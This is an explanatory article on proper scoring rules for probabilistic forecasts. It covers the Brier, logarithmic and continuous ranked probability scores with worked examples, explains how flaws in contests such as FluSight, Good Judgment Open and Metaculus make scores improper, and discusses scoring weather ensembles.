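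A proper rule can also be read as measuring the losses of people who act on the forecast. Suppose each reader of a flood forecast can take a precaution that costs c, where c varies by reader, and loses 1 if a flood comes without it. Each reader takes the precaution when the forecast chance of a flood is above their c. A reader who takes it needlessly wastes c, and one who is caught without it loses 1 − c more than if they had taken it. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the scoringrules software package, gives the theorem that every proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of these losses over readers with different values of c. The Brier score weights all values of c equally, while the log score gives much more weight to values near 0 or 1. Because their weights differ, two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently.

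### How the flu contest lost propriety

Organisers often start from a proper rule and change it for good practical reasons. The CDC's influenza contest, FluSight, asked teams to assign probabilities to bins and originally scored them with a "multibin" log score. This score counted the probability in the correct bin and in nearby bins, up to one week away for the timing of the season and up to five bins away for the level of illness. The organisers wanted to measure accuracy that mattered in practice, and counting nearby bins also made the score less sensitive to later data corrections.

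Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows how to exploit this. Suppose a team believes the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, with a chance of 1/3 each. If it reports these probabilities, its expected score is 0.270. If it claims to be certain of week 4, it scores 0, the best possible, because all three weeks fall within one week of its forecast.

The multibin score of a forecast equals the ordinary log score of a blurred copy of it, apart from a constant. Because the ordinary log score is proper, the team expects its best score when the blurred copy matches its belief. It should therefore submit a forecast sharper than its belief, which the blurring will spread out. For example, if the team gives week 4 a chance of 1/3 and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 a chance of 1/6 each, its best submission puts half the probability on week 3, half on week 5 and none on week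 4, even though it thinks week 4 is the most likely.

Bracher applied the trick to national forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season. The average score improved on all seven targets, from 0.30 to 0.19 for illness one week ahead and by 0.03 to 0.07 for the others. The altered forecasts had many spikes with gaps between them and would have been of little use to health officials. Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose, but a team that tunes its model to the contest's score could drift toward such forecasts without noticing.

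*Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* links a change in the contest's scoring, starting with the 2019/20 season, to Bracher's criticism and the published reply. After the change, the contest counted only the correct bin, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*.

The contest also capped the penalty at 10, because the log score is infinite if the outcome falls in a bin with zero probability. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out that the cap makes the score improper. A team that thinks a bin has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance can improve its expected score by reporting zero for that bin and spreading the probability over the others. The gain is at most about 0.00005 per bin, so this flaw matters far less than the multibin one.

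### Skill scores

Weather forecasters often report a skill score, which compares a forecast with a simple reference such as the historical frequency of the event. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to the reference's. A perfect forecast gets 1 and the reference gets 0, so higher is better, unlike with the Brier score itself. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

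The problem is clearest with a single question. Suppose an event has happened 10% of the time in the past, so the reference scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A forecaster now believes the chance is 30%. Dividing the forecaster's score by the reference score multiplies the penalty by 100 if the event doesn't happen, but increases it only slightly if it does. Honestly reporting 30% therefore has an expected skill of −5.5, while the best report, about 0.5%, has an expected skill of 0.63.

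The incentive to hedge shrinks as the number of questions grows, because each outcome then has little effect on the average in the denominator. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging a Brier skill score becomes negligible when there are many independent forecasts.

### Questions that resolve early

Many questions can resolve early as "yes" but not as "no", such as whether a minister will resign within a year. As of 2021, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days until the question resolved. Sempere and Lawsen show that this averaging makes the score improper.

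In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0%. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole average, and the score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of the average, and the score is p² × 2/52. The expected score is therefore 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p², which is lowest at p = 74%. The forecaster expects a score of 0.026 for reporting 74% and 0.081 for reporting the true 10%.

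The remedy is to fix the weight of every day in advance. Metaculus gives a score of zero to the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date and includes that time in the average. Any other fixed score would also keep the rule proper, since the forecaster can't change it by changing the forecast. Metaculus's example is the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, where a forecaster could otherwise start near 100% and come down later. Under this remedy, a forecaster who is right about an early event can get a surprisingly small score.

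Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the flaw during the government-sponsored tournaments from which superforecasting emerged, but other participants had voted against correcting it. This probably casts only a little doubt on the programme's famous results. In two invented scenarios, Sempere and Lawsen found that exaggerated probabilities gained roughly 10% to 20% compared with what a proper rule would have given, which is less than the programme's lead over competing groups.

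### Prizes for the top few

A proper rule gives the right incentive if forecasters care about their average score, but in a contest they care about their rank. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters competing for one prize, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which is 20% likely by their own estimate. By reporting anything above 90%, the first forecaster would instead win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

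Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Landgraf told the site that the winning entry came from modelling both the games and competitors' likely submissions, then searching for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

The incentive to distort forecasts also exists when players report whole distributions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments of five numerical questions under the scoring rule Metaculus then used. One player knew the true distribution of every answer and faced 30 less accurate players. That player finished in the top three in 13.5% of tournaments by reporting the truth, 16.2% by distorting one of the five distributions, and 17.3% by distorting two. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments, so chance could move it by about half a percentage point, and picking the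 best of many distortions slightly overstates the gain. In tournaments with about ten or more questions, distorting a single distribution helped much less.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises with their own proper score and falls with the average score of the others. Honest reporting then maximises the chance of winning, but on a single question the lottery picks its winner almost at random. For many independent questions, they run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. This picks the best forecaster almost surely as the number of questions grows.

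Metaculus compromises by paying a share of the prize money to everyone with a positive total Peer score, which measures how much better they did than the other forecasters. Each share is proportional to the square of that total. Squaring favours gambling, since a guaranteed total of 10 earns 100 shares while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns 200 on average. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because no single gamble then changes the total much.

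Any contest that rewards people for beating others also discourages them from sharing what they know. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, so few participants explained their forecasts that the organisers began to require comments. One forecaster in the site's top ten told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less after realising it was "better for me not to share".

### What propriety does not promise

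Propriety concerns average scores, so the worse forecaster can easily score better over a small number of questions. Suppose every question has a true chance of 80%, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 90%. On a single question, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time. After 20 questions, the second has a 21% chance of being ahead and a 21% chance of being tied. After 100 questions, the chance of being ahead is 8%. The average gap is only 0.01 per question, and it takes 256 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors. The fact that B scored better than A on one question about Danish deaths is therefore very weak evidence about who forecasts better in general.

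Large contests make the problem worse. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) finds in simulations that a more accurate forecaster will probably beat a less accurate one head to head, but that the winner of a large tournament is less likely to be one of the best than intuition suggests. With many contestants, a less accurate one often finishes first by luck.

A proper scoring rule also doesn't ensure that the forecaster does any research. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that all proper rules encourage forecasters to report their beliefs honestly, but that the rules differ in how strongly they encourage forecasters to learn more. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) consider an analyst who forecasts whether a project will succeed and receives 100 × (1 − Brier score). An analyst who starts at 50% and does no research receives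 75 for certain by reporting 50%. If research would move the analyst to either 75% or 25%, the expected payment rises to 81.25. An analyst whose research costs more than the 6.25 gain will skip it and truthfully report 50%.

A different proper rule can pay more for research. If the analyst gets 100 for a forecast on the correct side of 50% and nothing otherwise, the expected payment is 50 without research and 75 with it, so research is worth 25. But this rule pays the same for a correct forecast of 51% as for one of 99%. The rule that rewards research most has this form when the payer knows the analyst's starting probability and every payment must stay within fixed limits. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the Brier and log scores can each encourage research best in situations where the payer knows less about what the analyst could find out.

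Whether a forecaster reports honestly also depends on their attitude to risk. The analyst who reports 75% receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails. Someone who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to receive a certain 75, even after doing the research. Liu and Saona solve this by adjusting the payments to the analyst's known risk aversion. A payer who doesn't know the analyst's risk aversion can pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, since anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it.

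## The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on how much probability the forecast gave to what happened. For a list of options it is

S = −ln p,

where p is the probability of the option that occurred and ln is the natural logarithm. An outcome that had a probability of 100% scores 0, one that had 50% scores 0.69 and one that had 1% scores 4.61. In the binned versions of the two Danish forecasts, the bin for 5 thousand deaths or fewer has a probability of 2.3% under A and 15.9% under B. The outcome, 3.2, falls in that bin, so A scores 3.78 and B scores 1.84.

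In a continuous forecast every single value has probability zero, so the formula uses the density at the outcome y instead, S = −ln f(y). For a normal curve this becomes

S = ln(σ√(2π)) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term increases with the width of the distribution, and the second grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and the centre, measured in standard deviations. For the outcome of 3.2 thousand deaths, A scores 2.53 + 2.78 = 5.31 and B scores 3.22 + 0.70 = 3.92. B's first term is 0.69 higher than A's because B is twice as wide, but its second term is 2.09 lower. A would have scored better if deaths had come out between 8.2 and 21.8 thousand. The best normal curve centred on 15 for this outcome has a standard deviation of 11.8 and scores 3.89, only slightly better than B.

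The gap between the forecasts is larger for the bins (1.94) than for the densities (1.40). Most of the difference comes from the 6.7% probability that B assigns to negative deaths, which improves B's score for the lowest bin but adds nothing to its density at 3.2.

### Differences and levels

A density depends on the unit of measurement, so the logarithmic score does too. Counting deaths individually instead of in thousands divides every density by 1,000, which adds ln 1000 = 6.91 to every score.

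| Unit | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single deaths | 12.22 | 10.83 |
| Thousands | 5.31 | 3.92 |
| Hundreds of thousands | 0.71 | −0.69 |

B's score in the last row is negative because its density at the outcome is above 1. A score of 3.92 therefore has no meaning on its own, but the gap between the forecasts is 1.40 in every row.

Du (2020) proves in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the gap between two forecasts' scores also stays the same under any smooth one-to-one transformation of the quantity. Wind power, for example, is proportional to the cube of wind speed. If the speed turns out to be 10, converting two forecasts of speed into forecasts of its cube divides both densities at the outcome by 300. Both scores rise by 5.70, so scoring power instead of speed favors neither forecaster.

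### Surprise, likelihood and betting

With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. Dividing a natural-log score by 0.693 converts it to bits. A's score for the binned forecast is 5.5 bits, so an outcome of 5 thousand deaths or fewer should surprise someone who believes A about as much as five or six heads in a row. For densities, only the difference between two scores can be read this way. B's score is better than A's by 2.0 bits because B's density at 3.2 is four times A's, and each doubling is worth one bit. Meteorologists call the log score "ignorance" because it measures surprise in this way.

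The sum of log scores over many questions is minus the logarithm of the product of the densities. If the outcomes are independent given the forecasts, that product is the likelihood, which statisticians use to measure how well a model accounts for data. Choosing the model with the lowest total log score is therefore the same as maximum likelihood estimation, a standard way of fitting models. The score also fits Bayes' rule, by which someone who thought A and B equally likely to be the right description before the outcome should afterwards favour B by four to one.

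The remaining interpretation is in terms of a bettor's wealth. Suppose a bookmaker uses forecast A's probabilities to set fair odds on the five bins, so that a dollar on the lowest bin pays 1/0.023, or about $44. A bettor who believes forecast B spreads all their money over the bins in proportion to B's probabilities (Kelly betting). If the outcome falls in the lowest bin, the 15.9% placed there pays about seven times the bettor's starting wealth, and the logarithm of that ratio is the gap of 1.94 between the two scores. Over repeated bets the gaps add up, so an average advantage of 0.05 per question makes the bettor's money grow by about 5% per bet. Du points out that few readers of a forecast make such bets, and that those who do could score forecasts by the money they make. Du therefore puts more weight on the plainer interpretation, the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts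 gave to the outcome.

### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

For the log score, the average penalty for reporting the wrong distribution is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If outcomes follow a distribution with density q and the forecaster reports p, it is

D(q‖p) = ∫ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ) dy,

with a sum in place of the integral for a list of options. It is the average, over the outcomes that q produces, of how much worse p scores than q. It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. In the die example, reporting 5% for a six costs (1/6) × ln(0.167/0.05) + (5/6) × ln(0.833/0.95) = 0.091, the difference between the expected log scores of 0.542 and 0.451.

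For two normal curves with the same centre, the integral works out to ln(σₚ/σ_q) + σ_q²/(2σₚ²) − 1/2, which gives these expected scores for A and B:

| True distribution | Expected score of A | Expected score of B | Penalty for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.03 | 3.35 | 0.32 |
| B | 4.53 | 3.72 | 0.81 |

The penalty for reporting a curve half as wide as the true one is two and a half times the penalty for reporting one twice as wide. For comparison, a forecast with the right width but a centre off by one standard deviation has a penalty of 0.5.

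The divergence is also the average rate at which a bettor who knows q wins money from a bookmaker who sets odds by p. If p gives zero density to a range that has positive probability under q, the divergence is infinite.

### The locality theorem

A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through the probability or density given to the outcome. The log score is local, and Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that it is essentially the only proper score that is. Bernardo wanted to justify choosing experiments by the information they can be expected to yield, for scientists who cannot say what their results will be worth. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery give, with the sign changed so that lower is better, every smooth, proper, local score for a density is

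S = −a ln f(y) + g(y),

where a is a constant that is not negative and g is any function of the outcome alone. If a is zero, the score ignores the forecast. Otherwise a only sets the unit, such as bits, and g(y) adds the same amount to every forecaster's score, as the change from thousands to single deaths did.

*Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) states the version for lists, which requires more than two options. Let s(p) be the score when the option that occurs had probability p, and let s′ be its slope. An honest forecaster must gain nothing on average by moving a little probability from one option to another. If q is an option's true probability, q × s′(q) must therefore be equal for both options, whatever their true probabilities. Because there are more than two options, one probability can stay fixed while another varies, so q ×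 s′(q) must be the same for every q. The slope is then proportional to 1/q, which is true only of a logarithm.

With two options, one probability determines the other, so locality is a weaker condition and many rules satisfy it. The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is the square of 1 minus the probability given to what happened, so it is local too. With three options, the Brier score is not local. Suppose one forecaster reports 50%, 25% and 25%, another reports 50%, 50% and 0%, and the first option occurs. Both have a log score of 0.69. The Brier score for several options, which adds the squared errors of all of them, is 0.375 for the first forecaster and 0.5 for the second. Statisticians disagree about whether a score should ignore the probabilities given to the options that did not occur.

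Later work relaxed the definition to let a score use the shape of the density at the outcome. The best-known example is the score that Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2005. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, write it as the squared slope of ln f at the outcome plus twice its curvature. It gives 0.143 for A and −0.006 for B, so B again scores better. Multiplying the density by a constant leaves this score unchanged, which helps when a modeller knows the shape of a curve but cannot compute the total area under it. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, this property has made the score important in training models that generate images. They also report that a rule of this kind cannot be proper if it uses the slope but not the curvature.

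### Two costs

The log score has no upper limit. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives 0% to an outcome that then happens, their average score becomes infinite, however good their other forecasts were. With a normal curve, the penalty grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the centre. An outcome of 40 thousand deaths, five standard deviations above A's centre, would have given A a score of 15.0. A logistic curve with the same centre and standard deviation would have scored 10.1, because its penalty grows roughly in proportion to the distance. At the actual outcome, the normal curve scores 5.31 and the logistic curve 5.32.

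The other drawback is that the score needs a density, which quantile lists and samples do not supply. With samples, the choice of smoothing can affect the score more than the forecast does. Suppose each of the ten draws from A listed earlier, the lowest of which is 8, is replaced with a small normal curve. The score at 3.2 is 14.7 if the curves have a standard deviation of 1, 6.8 if it is 2, and 5.4 if it is 3. Gneiting and Raftery describe a different problem with rainfall, where a forecast has to put positive probability on exactly zero and an ordinary density does not exist there.

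Forecasters can also exploit density scores when the outcome can take only certain values. Deaths are whole numbers, so a count measured in thousands is always a multiple of 0.001. A forecaster could gather the probability around each multiple into a spike a thousand times narrower and a thousand times higher. This would improve the score by 6.9 whatever the outcome, although the forecaster knows nothing more about the epidemic. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 contest on predictive uncertainty. Scoring the probability of the observed whole number, instead of a density, removes the advantage.

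### How Metaculus uses it

Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score but reverses the sign, so higher is better there. On numerical questions it measures density relative to the question's range, so that a flat forecast has a density of 1. It then limits densities in both directions:

- It adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every curve, which keeps the penalty finite. On a range of 0 to 40 thousand deaths, that layer is 0.00025 per thousand. If 39 thousand people had died, it would have cut A's penalty from 14.0 to 8.3.
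- It limits how sharp a curve can be, with a maximum density of about 35. A normal curve reaches that height when its standard deviation is about 1.1% of the range, here some 460 deaths.

The log score treats an outcome beyond the end of the range like the answer to a yes/no question, so its distance from the end makes no difference. B gives a 0.6% probability to more than 40 thousand deaths, so it would get a log score of 5.1 whether 41 thousand or 400 thousand people died.

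The floor on densities keeps the score proper, unlike the cap of 10 in the CDC's influenza contest. It restricts which curves forecasters may submit, but a forecaster whose belief is a permitted curve still gets the best expected score by submitting it. A forecaster whose belief falls below the floor somewhere does best with the permitted curve that has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from that belief.

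Users see two rescaled versions of the score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that treats all outcomes as equally likely. For a yes/no question it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast gets 0, and certainty in the correct outcome would get 100. An 80% forecast gets 100 × (1 − 0.32) = +68 if the event happens and 100 × (1 − 2.32) = −132 if it doesn't.

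For a numerical question with a closed range, the Baseline score is 50 times the natural logarithm of the density multiplied by the width of the range. A's density at 3.2 is 0.0049 per thousand deaths. Multiplied by the range of 40 thousand, this is 0.197, so A's score is 50 × ln 0.197 = −81. B gets −11. The floor and the site's treatment of probability outside the range would shift these figures by a few points. Both forecasts did worse than a uniform forecast from 0 to 40 thousand, which gets 0.

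The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100 for yes/no questions and by 50 for numerical ones. If the only participants were A, B and the flat forecast, their Peer scores would be −75, +29 and +46. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. According to Metaculus's design notes, the Peer score replaced a comparison with the crowd's combined forecast, which beat most people and left them with discouraging negative scores. When Metaculus tried ranking users by their average Peer score, lucky people with fewer than five questions ranked highest. It now adds zeros to records with fewer than 40 questions to bring them up to 40.

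According to the same notes, Metaculus prefers the log score to the Brier score because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, and the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. For example, reporting 0.1% for an event with a true chance of 1% adds 0.014 to the expected penalty under the log score, about the same as reporting 58% for a coin toss. Under the Brier score, the coin toss error adds about 80 times as much to the expected penalty as the rare event error.

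Metaculus also surveyed its users about whether numerical questions should have a local score or one that uses the whole distribution. Many respondents found it odd that a local score gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. Many also found a score that uses the whole distribution unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. Opinion was fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the log score.

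## The continuous ranked probability score

The best-known score that uses the whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Matheson and Winkler published in 1976. Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular scoring rule in meteorology for numerical quantities. The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast. Forecast A scores 9.0 thousand deaths and forecast B scores 7.3 thousand, so B again does better. The CRPS can be calculated with three equivalent formulas, each useful for a different format of forecast.

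### Brier scores at every threshold

At a threshold x, the Brier score of a forecast is (1 − F(x))² if deaths come out at or below x and F(x)² if they come out above. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Plotted against x, that term is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and the CRPS measures the squared gap between the forecast CDF and the step.

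| Threshold, in thousands | Brier score of A | Brier score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.955 | 0.708 |
| 10 | 0.708 | 0.478 |
| 15 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| 25 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

Each of these thresholds represents a strip 5 thousand deaths wide. Multiplying the column totals by 5 gives 9.7 for A and 7.8 for B, and narrower strips bring these down to the exact values of 9.0 and 7.3. Most of A's penalty comes from the range between 5 and 10 thousand, where A was nearly sure that deaths would be higher. The formula weights every thousand deaths equally, but a scorer can add weights to the integral to emphasise one range, such as extreme outcomes.

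The CRPS extends an older score for ordered categories, the ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores of the cumulative probabilities. The scoringrules documentation gives an example with three ordered categories, where the highest occurs. A forecaster who was certain of the middle category gets the same Brier score as one who was certain of the lowest. Their ranked probability scores are 1 and 2 respectively, because the lowest category is further from the outcome.

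### Pinball loss at every level

A forecaster who reports a single quantile also needs a proper score. For a quantile q at level τ, the pinball loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q.

At the 80% level, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the quantile adds 0.8 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.2. These penalties are one fifth of the hospital network's costs for a missing and a leftover dose, so reporting the true 80% quantile minimises the expected loss, just as ordering that many doses minimised the network's expected cost. At the 50% level, the loss is half the absolute error of the median.

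The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. The table uses five evenly spaced levels.

| Level | A's quantile | A's loss | B's quantile | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.6 | 4.85 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 12.4 | 6.42 | 9.8 | 4.59 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 5.90 | 15.0 | 5.90 |
| 70% | 17.6 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 5.11 |
| 90% | 21.4 | 1.82 | 27.8 | 2.46 |

Twice the average loss is 9.3 for A and 7.3 for B, already close to the exact scores. The weighted interval score, which forecasting hubs use to score lists of quantiles, is based on the same approximation.

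The threshold and quantile formulas agree because they add up the same weighted area, one in vertical slices and the other in horizontal slices. The area is the region between the CDF and the step function on a graph. To the right of the outcome y, a point at height τ has weight 2(1 − τ). The vertical slice at a threshold x runs from F(x) up to 1, and its weights integrate to (1 − F(x))², which is the Brier score. The horizontal slice at height τ runs from y to the quantile q, so its length times its weight is 2(1 − τ)(q − y), which is twice the pinball loss. To the left of the outcome, the same argument works with a weight of 2τ.

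### Distances between draws

The remaining formula needs no CDF. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the average. The score is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws.

| In thousands of deaths | Average distance to the outcome | Half the average distance between draws | CRPS |
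|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 11.8 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Forecast B | 13.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 |

Draws from B lie further from the outcome on average than draws from A. B scores better because it had allowed for more spread.

This equals the sum of Brier scores because the distance between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. A threshold x above the outcome separates a draw from the outcome if the draw is above x, which has probability 1 − F. It separates two draws from each other with probability 2F(1 − F), and half of that is F(1 − F). The difference is (1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)², the Brier score at that threshold. For a threshold below the outcome, the same subtraction gives F − F(1 − F) = F².

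The subtraction also makes the score proper. Someone who believes A and is graded only on the average distance to the outcome would expect a score of 5.6 from reporting A and 4.0 from putting all the probability on 15, so they would hide their uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery point out the same flaw in a score based on squared distance. With half the spread subtracted, the same person expects 2.82 from reporting A, 3.28 from reporting B and 3.99 from reporting only 15. The penalty for a wrong distribution is the squared gap between its CDF and the true one, added up over all values, so it is 0.46 both for reporting B when A is true and for reporting A when B is true.

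### Normal forecasts and point forecasts

For a normal forecast the integral has an exact solution. With z = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ × [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where Φ is the CDF and φ the density of a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For A, z is −2.36, and the score is 5 × (2.317 + 0.049 − 0.564) = 9.01. For B, z is −1.18, and the score is 10 × (0.899 + 0.398 − 0.564) = 7.33. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with the R package scoringRules*, list about twenty families of curves for which their software uses such a formula.

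A point forecast is a distribution with all its probability on one value. Two draws from it are always identical, so the subtracted term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS can therefore compare a distribution directly with a single number. A forecaster who reported only the centre of B, 15 thousand, would have scored 11.8. Reporting B itself would have improved the score by 4.5 thousand deaths.

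The point forecast would have scored better than A if deaths had been within about 1.3 thousand of 15 thousand, which has a 21% probability under A. But if a normal forecast is correct, its average CRPS is 29% lower than the average absolute error of its median.

### Scoring an ensemble

The formula with distances applies directly to an ensemble or any other set of samples, without the smoothing that the logarithmic score needs. The score is the average distance from the m members to the outcome, minus half the average distance over all m² pairs of members. The ten draws from A in the first section (8, 11, 12, 14, 15, 15, 17, 18, 20 and 23) are on average 12.1 from the outcome. The distances over all 100 pairs add up to 474, so the score is 12.1 − 474/200 = 9.73.

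Comparing all pairs is slow for large samples, so Jordan and colleagues' software sorts the members first. Its formula is equivalent to treating the i-th smallest of m members as the quantile at level (i − ½)/m and doubling the average pinball loss. The five quantiles of A in the table above therefore also form a five-member ensemble with a score of 9.3.

This calculation treats the ensemble members as the only possible outcomes. If they are a sample from a larger distribution, the score is too high on average, because the m² pairs include each member paired with itself, and these zero distances lower the average distance between draws. The "fair" CRPS leaves out these pairs by dividing by m(m − 1) instead of m². For the ten draws this gives 12.1 − 474/180 = 9.47.

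The bias matters most when ensembles differ in size. If A is the true distribution, samples from A have the following average scores:

| Members | Plain CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.23 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 2.82 |
| 50 | 2.88 | 2.82 |

Without the correction, the same model would appear better when run fifty times instead of ten. The fair score is appropriate for evaluating the model behind the ensemble, and the plain score for evaluating the set of forecasts that users receive.

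With two members, the fair score is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. On average, the true distribution gets the best score. A wider distribution does worse because both members are drawn from it and often fall on the same side of the outcome, where they can both be far from it. Minimising the plain score with two members instead favours a distribution that is too narrow. If outcomes are normal and the members come from a normal distribution with the correct mean, the best standard deviation is only 38% of the true one.

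In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe a weakness in the fair score. If all members but one equal the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without affecting the score. An ensemble of 3.2 and 400 would score a perfect zero for Danish deaths. Exact matches are more likely in machine learning, where computers round numbers heavily to save time. Lang and colleagues therefore use an "almost fair" score, weighted 95% fair and 5% plain, under which the same ensemble scores 5.0.

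### Large cases dominate the average

Measuring deaths singly instead of in thousands multiplies every CRPS by 1,000 and leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged. But averaging the CRPS over cases of different sizes can cause problems. Suppose forecasters A and B predict deaths in a small country, where the true standard deviation is 5 thousand, and in a large one, where it is 50 thousand. Both centre their forecasts correctly. A reports the correct width for the small country and twice the correct width for the large one. B reports four times the correct width for the small country and the correct width for the large one.

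| Expected CRPS | Small country | Large country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too wide by a factor of 2 in the large country | 2.8 | 32.8 | 17.8 |
| Too wide by a factor of 4 in the small country | 5.2 | 28.2 | 16.7 |

The forecaster with the larger relative error gets the better average score, because the small country barely affects the average. Bolin and Wallin (2019) prove in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* that the CRPS penalty for a given small relative error is proportional to the standard deviation, while the logarithmic score's penalty does not depend on it. The same effect occurs in an epidemic, where a few weeks around the peak can outweigh months of quieter ones, and on a map of temperatures, where places far from any weather station count most because they are hardest to predict.

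Skill scores would even out the scale, but they are generally improper. For epidemics, Nikos Bosse and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS. The score stays proper because the logarithm only changes the scale on which the distribution is written. For example, the forecast in the first section had a median of 15 thousand deaths and gave a 68% chance that the outcome would be within a factor of two of that. On the logarithmic scale, this forecast is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.69, and its CRPS for the outcome of 3.2 thousand deaths is 1.16. A country with ten times the deaths and a forecast ten times as high would also get 1.16.

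The drawback of taking logarithms is that the score no longer measures error in numbers of deaths. For an outcome of 15 thousand, point forecasts of 7.5 and 30 thousand score equally badly, although one misses by twice as many deaths as the other. Zero has no logarithm, so scorers usually add 1 to every count. Predicting 0 deaths when there is 1 is then penalized as much as predicting 999 when there are 1,999, so random noise in weeks with few deaths can have a large influence on the score. Forecasts that put probability below zero, as A and B do, need adjusting before they can be scored.

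Bolin and Wallin's own remedy, the scaled CRPS, keeps the original quantity and divides by the forecast's own spread. With the sign changed so that lower is better, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

A scores 2.96 and B scores 2.36. If every number were ten times larger, both scores would rise by 1.15 and the gap would still be 0.60. The scaled CRPS is proper and as easy to compute from an ensemble as the ordinary CRPS. But it has no natural unit, and it cannot score a point forecast because its spread is zero.

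Both remedies also make sense only if small and large cases deserve equal attention. Bolin and Wallin give the counterexample of forecasting the number of people with a disease in each county, where removing the effect of scale gives a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one. A health ministry that wants to limit the total number of patients might prefer the ordinary CRPS.

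### Ensembles in weather forecasting

The CRPS suits weather services because it scores ensembles directly and also works for rainfall, where the CDF jumps at zero by the probability of no rain. The standard physics-based benchmark is the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre alters the starting conditions most in the directions where small errors grow fastest, and makes random changes during each run to represent flaws in the model.

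The first machine learning models in the field produced a single forecast. Developers trained them to minimise squared error, which rewards blurring. If a storm might arrive in either of two places, a sharp forecast of the wrong place is penalised twice, for the storm that didn't come and for the storm it missed. The safest forecast is a weak storm in both places. Ensembles of such models had too little spread.

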